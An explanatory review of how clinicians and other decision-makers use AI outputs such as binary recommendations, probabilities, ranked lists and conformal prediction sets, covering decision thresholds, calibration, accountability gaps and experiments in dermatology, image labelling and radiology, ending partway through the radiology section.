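# AI recommendations that rank options with probabilities: how decision-makers use them and who is accountable

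## What a tool can tell a decision-maker, and what accountability means

Decision-support tools are computer programs that take in facts about a case and advise the person who has to decide it. Hospitals, courts, banks and armed forces use them. Justice systems have used AI to predict reoffending for more than 15 years (Villiger, 2026, *AI-assisted rational decision-making*). The simplest tools recommend one course of action. Others give a probability, and many now rank several options, with a probability or score for each. The form of the output affects how well people decide. It also affects who can fairly be held accountable for the result, because each form leaves a different part of the decision to the person reading it.

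### One patient, three outputs

Suppose a 68-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever, a cough and a hazy chest X-ray. The hospital runs a statistical model on her record. The model's designers could have set it up to show the doctor any one of these (the figures are invented):

- "Treat."
- "72% chance of bacterial infection."
- "Drug A, 86% chance of success. Drug B, 83%. Drug C, 74%."

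"Treat" is a binary recommendation, which the doctor can only accept or reject. If she disagrees, she has little to argue with, because she sees the same word whether the model put the chance of infection at 99% or at 11%. Given the 72%, she has to judge for herself whether it is high enough to act on, and then which drug to give. The third output, a ranked list, leaves her to choose among three drugs.

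Villiger says that a rational choice requires beliefs about what the options are, what outcomes each could lead to, how probable those outcomes are, and how much value they would bring. The recommendation "treat" already settles all four. The 72% is only one input to the probabilities. The ranked list supplies the options, one outcome for each, and that outcome's probability. It leaves the values to the doctor only in part, though it seems to leave them entirely.

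### The decision threshold

The doctor who sees 72% can make two mistakes. She can treat a patient who has no infection (a false alarm), or leave untreated a patient who has one (a miss). Write p for the probability of infection, and count the cost of each mistake relative to the right decision for the same patient. Then:

expected cost of treating = (1 − p) × C_false_alarm

expected cost of not treating = p × C_miss

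Treating is the better bet when the cost of treating is the smaller of the two, which rearranges to:

p > C_false_alarm / (C_false_alarm + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a needless course of antibiotics does 1 unit of harm and a missed infection does 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a patient with a 72% probability of infection is far above it. If the treatment were a dangerous operation and the illness usually cleared up by itself, needless treatment might do 9 units of harm and a missed illness 1. The threshold would then be 90%, and a 72% probability would be a reason to wait.

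This is a short form of a model that the physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine. *The threshold model revisited* lays out the full version, which assigns a value to each of the four combinations of treated or untreated and ill or well. C_miss is then how much worse off an ill patient is without treatment, and C_false_alarm is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. The model allows only two patient states and two actions, while real wards have more of both. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* states this simplification.

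The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how someone weighs the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is counting a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought of it that way. A binary recommendation such as "treat" also depends on a cut-off, and whoever set it has already decided how many false alarms one miss is worth. A doctor who is given the probability can weigh the two errors herself.

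In the INSPIRE trials, four randomised trials of antibiotic prescribing, software checked each order for an extended-spectrum antibiotic, the kind doctors use against resistant bacteria. It estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection from more than 60 variables, and if the risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) analysed the 36,861 trial patients who had cancer. Doctors may be less willing to hold back on antibiotics for these patients because weakened immunity can mask how serious an infection is. In hospitals with the prompts, use of extended-spectrum drugs in the first three days fell by 17% to 27%, and the analysis found no evidence that transfers to intensive care or length of stay got worse. The programme also included education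 and personal feedback for doctors, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the prompts alone.

The trial used the same 10% threshold for patients with cancer as for everyone else. Under the formula, that threshold implies that leaving a resistant infection without the right drug is nine times as bad as giving a needless extended-spectrum course. For a patient with almost no white blood cells, a doctor might reasonably put the ratio at 19, which gives a threshold of 5%. She should then override the prompt whenever the estimate is between 5% and 10%. The trial rules let her override for any reason, but she needs to know the estimate to identify those cases.

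A ranked list is in one way the most open of the three forms, but someone still chose what counts as success and which options appear. Suppose success in the invented case means leaving hospital within 14 days, and drug A carries a 5% risk of kidney damage, which this definition ignores. If the patient values recovery at 100 and kidney damage at minus 80, drug A has an expected value of 86 − 4 = 82. Drug B has no such risk and an expected value of 83, so it should be first. Ranking by success probability gives the same order as ranking by expected value only if all successes are equally good, all failures are equally bad, and side effects either don't matter or are the same for every option. The list also omits "no antibiotic", and a hurried doctor may not think to add it. The top option's probability also tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to come top if its probability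 has been overestimated.

### Whether a diagnosis is right and whether an action works

The 72% and the 86% are different kinds of claim, though they look alike on a screen. The 72% concerns whether the patient has a bacterial infection, which is already true or false, and a laboratory culture may settle it within days. The 86% is a causal claim about what would happen if the doctor gave drug A. On its own, it does not tell the doctor how much good the drug would do.

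Suppose, for example, that 85% of infected patients recover on drug A and 50% recover without any antibiotic, while 90% of patients with some other illness recover either way. For a patient with a 72% chance of infection, the chance of recovery on drug A is 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.90, or about 86%. Without an antibiotic it is 0.72 × 0.50 + 0.28 × 0.90, or about 61%. The drug adds 25 percentage points, but a doctor who sees only the 86% may think it adds far more.

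Such figures can mislead when they are drawn from past records. Suppose 100 patients received an old drug and 100 a new one, and doctors mostly kept the new drug for hard cases. Of the patients on the old drug, 80 were mildly ill and 20 severely ill, while 20 of those on the new drug were mildly ill and 80 severely ill. Among the mildly ill, 90% recovered on the old drug and 95% on the new. Among the severely ill, 50% recovered on the old drug and 60% on the new. The new drug did better in both groups, yet in total 82 patients recovered on the old drug and only 67 on the new one. A model trained on the totals would rank the old drug first.

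Adding each patient's severity to the model fixes this example but not the general problem, because doctors also act on things that nobody records, such as how frightened a patient looks. A trial that assigns drugs at random avoids this problem, because a patient's condition then doesn't affect which drug they receive. Without such a trial, the success probabilities depend on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced the earlier choices.

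The same difficulty arises outside medicine. Villiger's example of a useful AI prediction is the chance that a prisoner will reoffend if a court releases him. His analysis assumes ideal conditions, in which AI draws correct conclusions wherever the relevant data exist. But some of the data for this question cannot exist, because nobody observes what a prisoner would have done if he had been free during the months he spent in prison, just as nobody observes how a patient on drug A would have fared on drug B. A hospital can therefore check a ranked list only on the options that doctors chose, whereas it can check a diagnosis model against every patient who later has a reliable test.

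### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

How much the doctor can rely on the 72% figure depends on the model's record. Two properties matter, and a model can have one without the other. The table shows invented forecasts by three models for the same 100 patients, 30 of whom turned out to have an infection.

| Patients | Number | Infected | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
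| Low risk | 60 | 3 | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Medium risk | 20 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| High risk | 20 | 17 | 85% | 30% | 100% |
| Brier score | | | 0.104 | 0.210 | 0.110 |

Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Model 1 is calibrated because 3 of the 60 patients it gave a 5% probability had an infection, as did 10 of the 20 at 50% and 17 of the 20 at 85%. Discrimination is how well a model gives higher probabilities to patients who have the infection than to those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infected patient a higher probability than a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counting half. Model 1 has an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

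Model 2 gives every patient the base rate, 30%, as their probability of infection. It is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the patients had an infection, but its AUC is exactly 0.5. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that any predictor which ignores the evidence and repeats the base rate is calibrated and uninformative. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, so the treatment threshold is 10%. A doctor using model 2 treats all 100 patients, which produces 70 false alarms and a total loss of 70. With model 1, she leaves the low-risk group untreated and has 3 misses and 13 false alarms, for a total loss of 27 + 13 = 40.

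Model 3 ranks the patients exactly as model 1 does, so its AUC is the same, but its probabilities are too extreme. This does no harm at a threshold of 10%, because the doctor treats the same people with either model. But if a doctor considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm, her threshold is about 3%. With model 1's estimate of 5%, she treats the low-risk group and has 57 false alarms. With model 3's estimate of 0%, she leaves the group untreated and has 3 misses, which are as bad as 90 false alarms. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves the general result that if predictions are calibrated, a decision-maker with any set of payoffs does best by acting on them as though they were correct, and that only calibrated predictions guarantee this for everyone. This matters a good deal when a developer sells one model to many users without knowing their payoffs.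 However, a score can be calibrated in each of two groups and still produce different error rates in them.

The Brier score puts both properties into one number. For each case, take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Model 3 scores slightly worse than model 1 because it exaggerates, and model 2 scores much worse because it lacks information.

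A good Brier score does not show that a tool suits a particular decision. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two hypothetical tests for a condition that 20% of patients have, and that is easy to cure if found early but otherwise fatal. The first test finds 95% of cases and wrongly flags half of the healthy patients. The second finds only half of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy patients. Any sensible doctor would want the first test, yet it has the worse Brier score, 0.41 against 0.14, if each result counts as a forecast of 0 or 1. The score penalizes a miss and a false alarm equally, although a miss here can be fatal and a false alarm is much less harmful. Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which counts the cases a test finds and subtracts the false alarms, weighted according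 to the decision threshold. At a threshold of 5%, the first test has the higher net benefit.

Brier devised his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses rain to illustrate thresholds: a person who minds getting soaked three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. Rain forecasts are easy to check because the forecaster learns the outcome by the next evening. After a year or two, the forecaster has given a 70% chance on enough days to see whether it rained on about 70% of them, and can adjust later forecasts if it did not. A doctor who forecasts five-year survival has to wait five years to check the forecast, and by then the treatment and the model may both have changed.

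### Who decides, who must explain, who pays

A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If the patient with the cough turns out to have no bacterial infection, 72% may still have been the right figure, since 28 in every 100 such patients would have none. Finding a fault in the model takes a record of many cases, and an injured patient or a court usually has only one.

Accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, is easier to handle as three questions: who decides, who must explain, and who pays or is punished. The answers can be three different parties. In the invented case, the doctor decides on the prescription, but the developer chose the cut-off or the definition of success, and the hospital, as deployer, chose to put the tool on her screen. She can explain why she followed the advice, but probably not why the model put the chance at 72% rather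 than 40%. Compensation might come from her insurer, the hospital or the developer, depending on the law. Ordinary people also separate these questions. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected the developers to pay more.

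*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that learning machines can create a gap in which nobody can justly be held responsible for a harm. In this account, responsibility requires control, so a person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual. The user is then responsible for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible for defects. But if a machine goes on learning after the sale, neither the maker nor the user can predict what it will do. If neither has control, blaming either would be unjust.

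One of Matthias's own examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, suggests an objection. The program was meant for rural areas with no senior pathologist to check the result, so its makers designed it to hardly ever miss a cancer and accepted more false positives in return. Matthias holds that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a particular false positive. But somebody chose the decision threshold that balances misses against false positives, knew roughly what it would do, and can give reasons for it. Matthias partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that a good statistical record does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. That seems right about blame for one patient's wrong result, but it doesn't address responsibility for the threshold, which the makers fully controlled.

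Later philosophers have divided the gap into several. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's scheme, in which there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the reasons for a decision (to those affected or to the public), or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The gap in explanation seems easiest to narrow. For example, a hospital can log both the treatment a doctor approved and the information she could see when she approved it.

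Matthias was concerned with failures for which no one can be blamed, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes failures that are blamed on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, two junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft had to take over amid confusing alarms, and they stalled the plane. The French investigators named the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news reports began with the pilots'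 role. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, using the example of a nurse who is blamed for not catching a chatbot's advice to give a medicine that could harm the patient.

Blame does not always fall on the operator, and Elish herself gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the software. Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame and leaves legal liability aside.

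Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that people shift responsibility for a shared error onto the human member of a human-AI team, even when they are that human. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of harm involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then told the jurors that a machine cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. The AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is measured. This only partly supports Elish, because a victim is not an operator. It does suggest that when a machine cannot be held at fault, the blame will not automatically pass to the company that deployed it.

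Elish's operators mostly lacked the means to prevent the harm, but other people have the means and do not use them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, as when the doctor reads "treat" and never looks at the X-ray. It leads to over-reliance, which is following a tool when it is wrong. Under-reliance is ignoring the tool when it is right. Trusting a model because it has a good record is neither. Elish cites research which found that pilots' awareness generally drops as automation increases and that their skills fade with disuse. These findings apply only loosely to advice tools, because an autopilot flies while the pilot watches, whereas a doctor with a ranked list has to act every time.

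The number of options people can choose from may affect how responsible they feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and software made six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the selectable actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. In the final round, every action ended in a crash. People with one selectable action felt less responsible than the other groups, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The single-action group also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine rounds, where the software never removed the correct action. Cutting six options to two brought no detectable gain in accuracy. The participants were novices in a simulation,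 and how responsible they felt doesn't measure how much control they had. Faas and colleagues worry that designers might exploit the difference in felt responsibility by adding pseudo-choices, options that give the overseer no real power to prevent harm. An example would be a ranked list with one plausible drug and two that no doctor would prescribe.

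## Experiments with skin lesions and photographs

Much of the evidence on how people use lists with probabilities comes from experiments with pictures. In these experiments, many people can judge the same picture, and the researchers know the right answer. Skin lesions suit this kind of test because doctors diagnose them largely by eye and a laboratory can examine the tissue afterwards.

### Four kinds of advice on the same lesions

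Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, compared several forms of AI advice on one task. They trained a neural network to tell apart seven kinds of pigmented skin lesion in magnified photographs. They counted three as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a category of very early cancers and their precursors. The other four, which included ordinary moles, were benign.

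The 302 participants came from 41 countries. Just over half were board-certified dermatologists, and most of the rest were trainee dermatologists or general practitioners. Each test had 28 photographs, four of each kind. Participants diagnosed each lesion unaided, and then again with one of four kinds of support:

- the network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant
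- similar photographs with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from its collection
- the share of 511 earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis

Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when participants saw the seven probabilities. The earlier raters' votes, which also gave a figure for every diagnosis, improved accuracy too. The single malignancy probability and the similar photographs did not. Participants spent about 16 seconds per lesion with the photographs, compared with less than 5 with the seven probabilities, and looked at fewer photographs as the test went on.

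The researchers' explanation is that the output has to fit the task. An 84% chance of malignancy doesn't help anyone choose among the three diagnoses it leaves open. They add that it may be useful for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The main experiment did not test that decision, so it doesn't show that seven numbers are better than one for every purpose.

A smaller experiment in the same study looked at treatment decisions. Eleven doctors reviewed lesions they had earlier examined in person, this time with the seven probabilities, without being told that the cases were their own. They switched from excision to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, with no matching increase in wrong switches for malignant ones. The full list can evidently help with treatment decisions too, though the experiment did not compare it with the single probability.

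Participants switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis at a malignancy probability below 25%, rather than at 50%, and the researchers later used 17% as the participants' cut-off. Under the threshold formula, a 17% cut-off corresponds to judging a missed cancer about five times as bad as a false alarm, though nobody had told participants to weigh the errors that way. However, 12 of the 28 lesions in each test were malignant, and participants who noticed how common cancers were had another reason to lean towards a malignant answer.

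It is less clear that the participants added anything to the network. With its help, they identified 77.0% of lesions correctly. The network alone averaged 77.7% across the seven diagnoses on its benchmark test. The participants' tests had equal numbers of all seven, so a participant who always chose the network's top diagnosis could expect to score about as well as participants did with help. Tschandl and colleagues got better results from a different combination, in which they averaged the network's probabilities with the pooled answers of three to five people per photograph. This reached 81.0%, compared with 76.9% for the network alone and 73.7% for the pooled people alone.

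### How rank and probability gaps move people

Participants who changed their diagnosis after seeing the seven probabilities almost always switched to the network's first choice. Those who kept a different diagnosis had usually picked one that the network ranked second or third. Participants rarely kept a diagnosis ranked lower than that. They also switched more often when the network gave its first choice a much higher probability than their own diagnosis.

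These observations of which lesions people changed their minds on don't isolate the effect of the probabilities. The first choice always has the highest probability, so the effects of rank and probability are hard to separate. A large gap between the probabilities may also occur when a photograph is easy to diagnose, and a second look at such a photograph would have changed some minds anyway.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested ranked AI recommendations with and without probabilities. They asked 201 people to name the plant or animal in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels. Everyone answered once without advice and again after seeing the labels in order of probability. About half also saw the probabilities, as numbers with coloured bars.

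People got 36% right unaided, 52% when shown only the order, and 57% when shown the order and the probabilities. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the order, although the second look may account for part of it. The probabilities added about five points without making people noticeably more confident. But a person who always chose the first label would have scored 59%, so on average neither group gained by departing from it.

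A ranked list is tested only when its first option is wrong and a lower one is right. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) included two such cases in an office task in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. Their 104 participants played customer-service agents and answered ten emails, choosing each reply from eight templates that the screen listed in order of likely fit. In the two test cases, the right reply was second on the list. One group saw a decimal number beside each template and the other saw a traffic light.

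| Email | First option (wrong) | Second option (right) | Correct with decimals | Correct with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Ninth | 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light steered people away from the right reply in the sixth email, and that the two yellow lights in the ninth looked like a tie, which left the choice to the participant, whereas the decimals still showed one option ahead. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Among people who saw decimals, more followed the wrong first option when the gap was 14 points than when it was 26, the reverse of what the skin study would predict. The ninth email may have been harder. Every participant saw the same figures with the same emails, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.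 It does show that the choice of symbol can matter a good deal when the tool is wrong, since it made a difference of 12 points in one case and 22 in the other.

### When the top answer is wrong

In a further experiment with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues altered their network's output. They took photographs for which the network had ranked the correct diagnosis first and rearranged the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first instead. Accuracy rose by a median of 9.5% with the network's real output but fell by a median of 6.3% with the altered output, which left participants at every level of experience less accurate than they had been alone.

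The format did not prevent this over-reliance, even though the altered list still showed all seven diagnoses, including the right one. The researchers think the loss comes with the gain, because people have to trust a tool to benefit from it, and that trust leaves them vulnerable when it fails.

A tool can also be wrong without anyone tampering with it. The researchers' network named the correct diagnosis for 53.9% of the photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, compared with 76.2% of the benchmark images. Some of the patients' photographs were of poor quality, and others showed kinds of lesion missing from the training data.

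When the first diagnosis of experts (people with more than ten years' experience) differed from the network's, they changed it 29.8% of the time if they were confident in it and 53.9% if they were not. The least experienced tended to accept the network's diagnosis even when they were confident in their own. Experts' results improved by 13.4% on diagnoses they had been unsure of and fell by 0.7% on those they had been confident about, though the fall was not statistically significant.

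Tschandl and colleagues conclude that confident experts should ignore the tool or not use it at all. The evidence for such a firm rule is thin. Only 15 participants counted as experts, and the researchers did not ask them how confident they were. Instead, they treated an answer as confident if the person gave it faster than that person's average. The rule would also prevent the tool from helping when a confident expert is mistaken, and a doctor who had followed it would find those cases the hardest to explain afterwards.

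A later experiment measured confidence directly and showed participants a single AI answer instead of a list. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, drawn from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. People who rated themselves more confident on a five-point scale were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (odds ratio 0.58). This behaviour is consistent with the skin study, but the analysis does not address whether the participants' confidence was justified.

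There is better evidence that novices benefit more. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies and 67,700 diagnostic evaluations. AI support made every group of clinicians better at detecting skin cancers and recognizing harmless lesions. Non-dermatologists gained most, although they are also the least able to tell when the AI's top answer is wrong.

### How to build a prediction set

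A tool can also show a prediction set instead of probabilities. This is a list of possible answers that contains the true one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 95%. The list gets longer as cases get harder for the model. Most such tools use a method called conformal prediction.

One reason to do this is that a neural network's percentages can be unreliable. The network gives each label a raw score, and a function called softmax rescales the scores to add up to 100%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this step does not calibrate the percentages. The seven probabilities in the skin study also came from softmax.

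Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the simplest recipe. Applied to skin lesions, with invented figures, it goes as follows:

1. Collect 99 photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training the network.
2. For each one, take the percentage that the network gave to the true diagnosis and subtract it from 100. If the true diagnosis got 90%, the score is 10. If it got only 8%, the score is 92. A high score means that the network did badly.
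3. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 95th. Suppose it is 92. This is the cut-off.
4. For a new photograph, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have, and include every diagnosis that scores 92 or less. In other words, include everything to which the network gives at least 8%.

Suppose the network gives a new lesion a 55% probability of being melanoma, 30% a mole, 10% a benign keratosis and 5% everything else together. The prediction set contains the first three diagnoses. If the network gives another lesion a 97% probability of being a mole, the set contains only "mole".

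The 95% comes from a counting argument. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the unknown score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In 95 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the true diagnosis. With n photographs and an accepted error rate α, the cut-off is the score in place (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. The network's percentages don't have to be right for this to work, but a poor network needs longer sets to reach 95%.

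The guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. Imagine 1,000 lesions, of which 900 are moles and 100 are melanomas. If the sets contain the right answer for 880 of the moles and 70 of the melanomas, they meet the 95% guarantee but omit the correct diagnosis for 30% of the melanomas. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe these sets as a personal measure of uncertainty. Designers can aim for 95% within each of several groups, but this takes more data.

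Dropping the probabilities also removes information that a doctor may need. A doctor who wants a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma exceeds 10% can compare a calibrated probability with her threshold. If she sees only the set "melanoma, mole", the network's figure for melanoma could be 8% or 90%. Hullman and colleagues observe that a set doesn't show how credible each member is, so the reader has to invent a strategy for choosing among them. One strategy is to prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set. Prediction sets suit someone that cautious, but this doctor would send a great many people with moles for biopsy if she followed it.

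### Prediction sets against lists of fixed length

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) recruited 600 people to each label 16 photographs using a searchable list of 1,000 labels. One group had no help. The other groups saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set meant to include the correct label 95% of the time. The prediction set listed labels in order but without probabilities. All participants could choose labels that weren't displayed.

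Each person saw four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost effects. The corrupted photographs no longer resembled those used to set the cut-off, which breaks the assumption behind the 95% figure.

Across all the photographs, people without help got 41% right. This rose to 63% when they saw the top answer, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the prediction set. Results varied widely around these averages, which depend on the mix of photographs.

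On easy photographs, prediction sets did no better than the other displays and sometimes did worse. When the easy photographs were corrupted, participants' accuracy was about 90% with the top answer, 86% with the top ten and 80% with the set, although all three displays always contained the right label. On hard ordinary photographs, the sets looked best when they were fairly short. When they averaged eight labels, accuracy was 74% with the set, 65% with the top ten and 56% with the top answer, though the margins of error overlapped. When the sets averaged about 50 labels, accuracy with them was 53%.

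The results were most striking for the hard corrupted photographs, which the table divides by whether the model's prediction set was shorter or longer.

| Display | Shorter sets (average 30 labels): right label shown | Accuracy | Longer sets (average 91 labels): right label shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top answer | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
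| Prediction set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

For photographs in the longer-set group, people did at least as well without advice as with it. Seeing ten mostly wrong answers cut their accuracy from 52% to 30%. The prediction sets caused no such drop, because they grew long enough to still include the right label, but a list of 91 labels did not help either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a tool might do better to withhold its predictions on cases like these, though it would have to be able to detect them. Each of the two groups contained only ten photographs, so the exact percentages could change with a different selection.

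People often chose the wrong label even when the right one was on the screen. When people with a prediction set got an ordinary photograph wrong, the set had contained the right label 60% of the time, and for people with the top ten answers the figure was 80%. People were also more likely to choose only from the display when it was longer. On ordinary photographs, about 95% of the people with ten answers took all their labels from the list, while only 39% of those with a single answer always accepted it. People who see one doubtful answer seem more willing to search for another.

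Participants also overestimated what the displays were worth to them. Each correct label earned 25 cents, so the displays raised average earnings by somewhat less than a dollar. Participants offered to pay between $1.70 and $1.84 on average for the same display in another round. They offered no more for the prediction set than for the top ten.

Cresswell and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Their main experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object after seeing it for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, one group had no help, one saw the model's top three answers and one saw a prediction set. The researchers tuned the sets to contain the right answer about as often as the top three did (between 92% and 98% of the time). In all three tasks, people were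 more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with prediction sets and 55% with the top three.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared prediction sets with different things. Zhang and colleagues compared them with lists that included probabilities, which showed people how confident the model was. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately showed neither probabilities nor the model's order, so a list of three answers looked the same whether the model's confidence was high or low. The length of the prediction set was the only sign of uncertainty that participants received. Cresswell and colleagues therefore showed that some information about uncertainty is better than none, but not that a set is better than a ranked list with probabilities.

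The sets also differed in length. Cresswell and colleagues used 10 or 20 possible answers, and their sets had between 1.7 and 2.5 members on average. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 possible answers, and their sets could contain dozens. The benefit Cresswell and colleagues found was greatest when the set had only one member. Such a set is in effect a single recommendation that appears only when the model is confident. When they repeated the emotion task with slightly longer sets, averaging 2.8 labels instead of 2.5, accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. Zhang and colleagues deliberately balanced easy and hard photographs, so one-label sets were rarer in their experiment than they would be in ordinary use of the same model.

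A skin clinic with seven possible diagnoses would get short sets, so the experiment by Cresswell and colleagues is the closer match in that respect. But its participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks, and they learned the right answer after every trial. Doctors often wait days for a laboratory result, and they may never get one for a lesion they decide to leave alone.

### Old models and restricted choices

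The image models in these experiments are old by the standards of 2026. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer one, PanDerm, trained on more than two million images of skin disease. It improved clinicians' accuracy in diagnosing skin cancer from magnified photographs by 11%. With its help, health workers who were not dermatologists improved by 16.5% at listing the likely diagnoses across 128 skin conditions.

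The older experiments are still good evidence of how people respond to a rank or a percentage, because that depends on the people, but they are poor evidence of how often a current tool's first answer will be wrong, and so of how much the advice helps or harms overall. Model quality can also change which display works best. Cresswell and colleagues ran their object task with two models, whose first answers were right 61% and 83% of the time. The better model greatly helped people who saw prediction sets, because it produced many more sets with only one label. It helped people who saw three answers much less, since they still had to choose among three.

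Another design requires people to choose from within the set, which none of these experiments did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier large experiment by Straitouri and colleagues in which this restriction improved accuracy. People who could answer freely sometimes found the right answer when the set lacked it, but more often they chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

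De Toni and colleagues also prove that the standard method does not always produce the best set for a human reader. In their example, three possible answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second with the third, but often confuses either of them with the first. If the tool shows her all three, she is right 49% of the time. If it shows her only the second and third, she is right 60% of the time.

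The tool has raised the doctor's accuracy by hiding the most likely answer. In the 40% of cases where that answer is correct, she is certain to be wrong. The calculation counts every error as equally bad, so no clinic could accept this trade-off if the hidden answer were melanoma. The forced choice also shifts responsibility away from the doctor in those cases, because Matthias's account requires that a responsible person be able to choose freely among the alternatives, and the designer has removed the correct one before she looks at the screen.

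## Radiologists given probabilities for chest X-rays

In the photograph experiments, people and software worked from the same picture. A hospital doctor usually has information that the software lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and blood results. People often give this as a reason to leave the decision to a person, but the extra information helps only if the doctor can combine it properly with the software's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) tested whether professional radiologists can do this.

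### What the radiologists saw and recorded

The 227 participants came mostly from companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers, and 33 came from a hospital group in Vietnam. They read the chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that uses only the X-ray and gives a separate probability for each of several chest conditions. The main results concern two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

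Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Before starting, the radiologists studied the AI's past performance and 50 example cases with its output.

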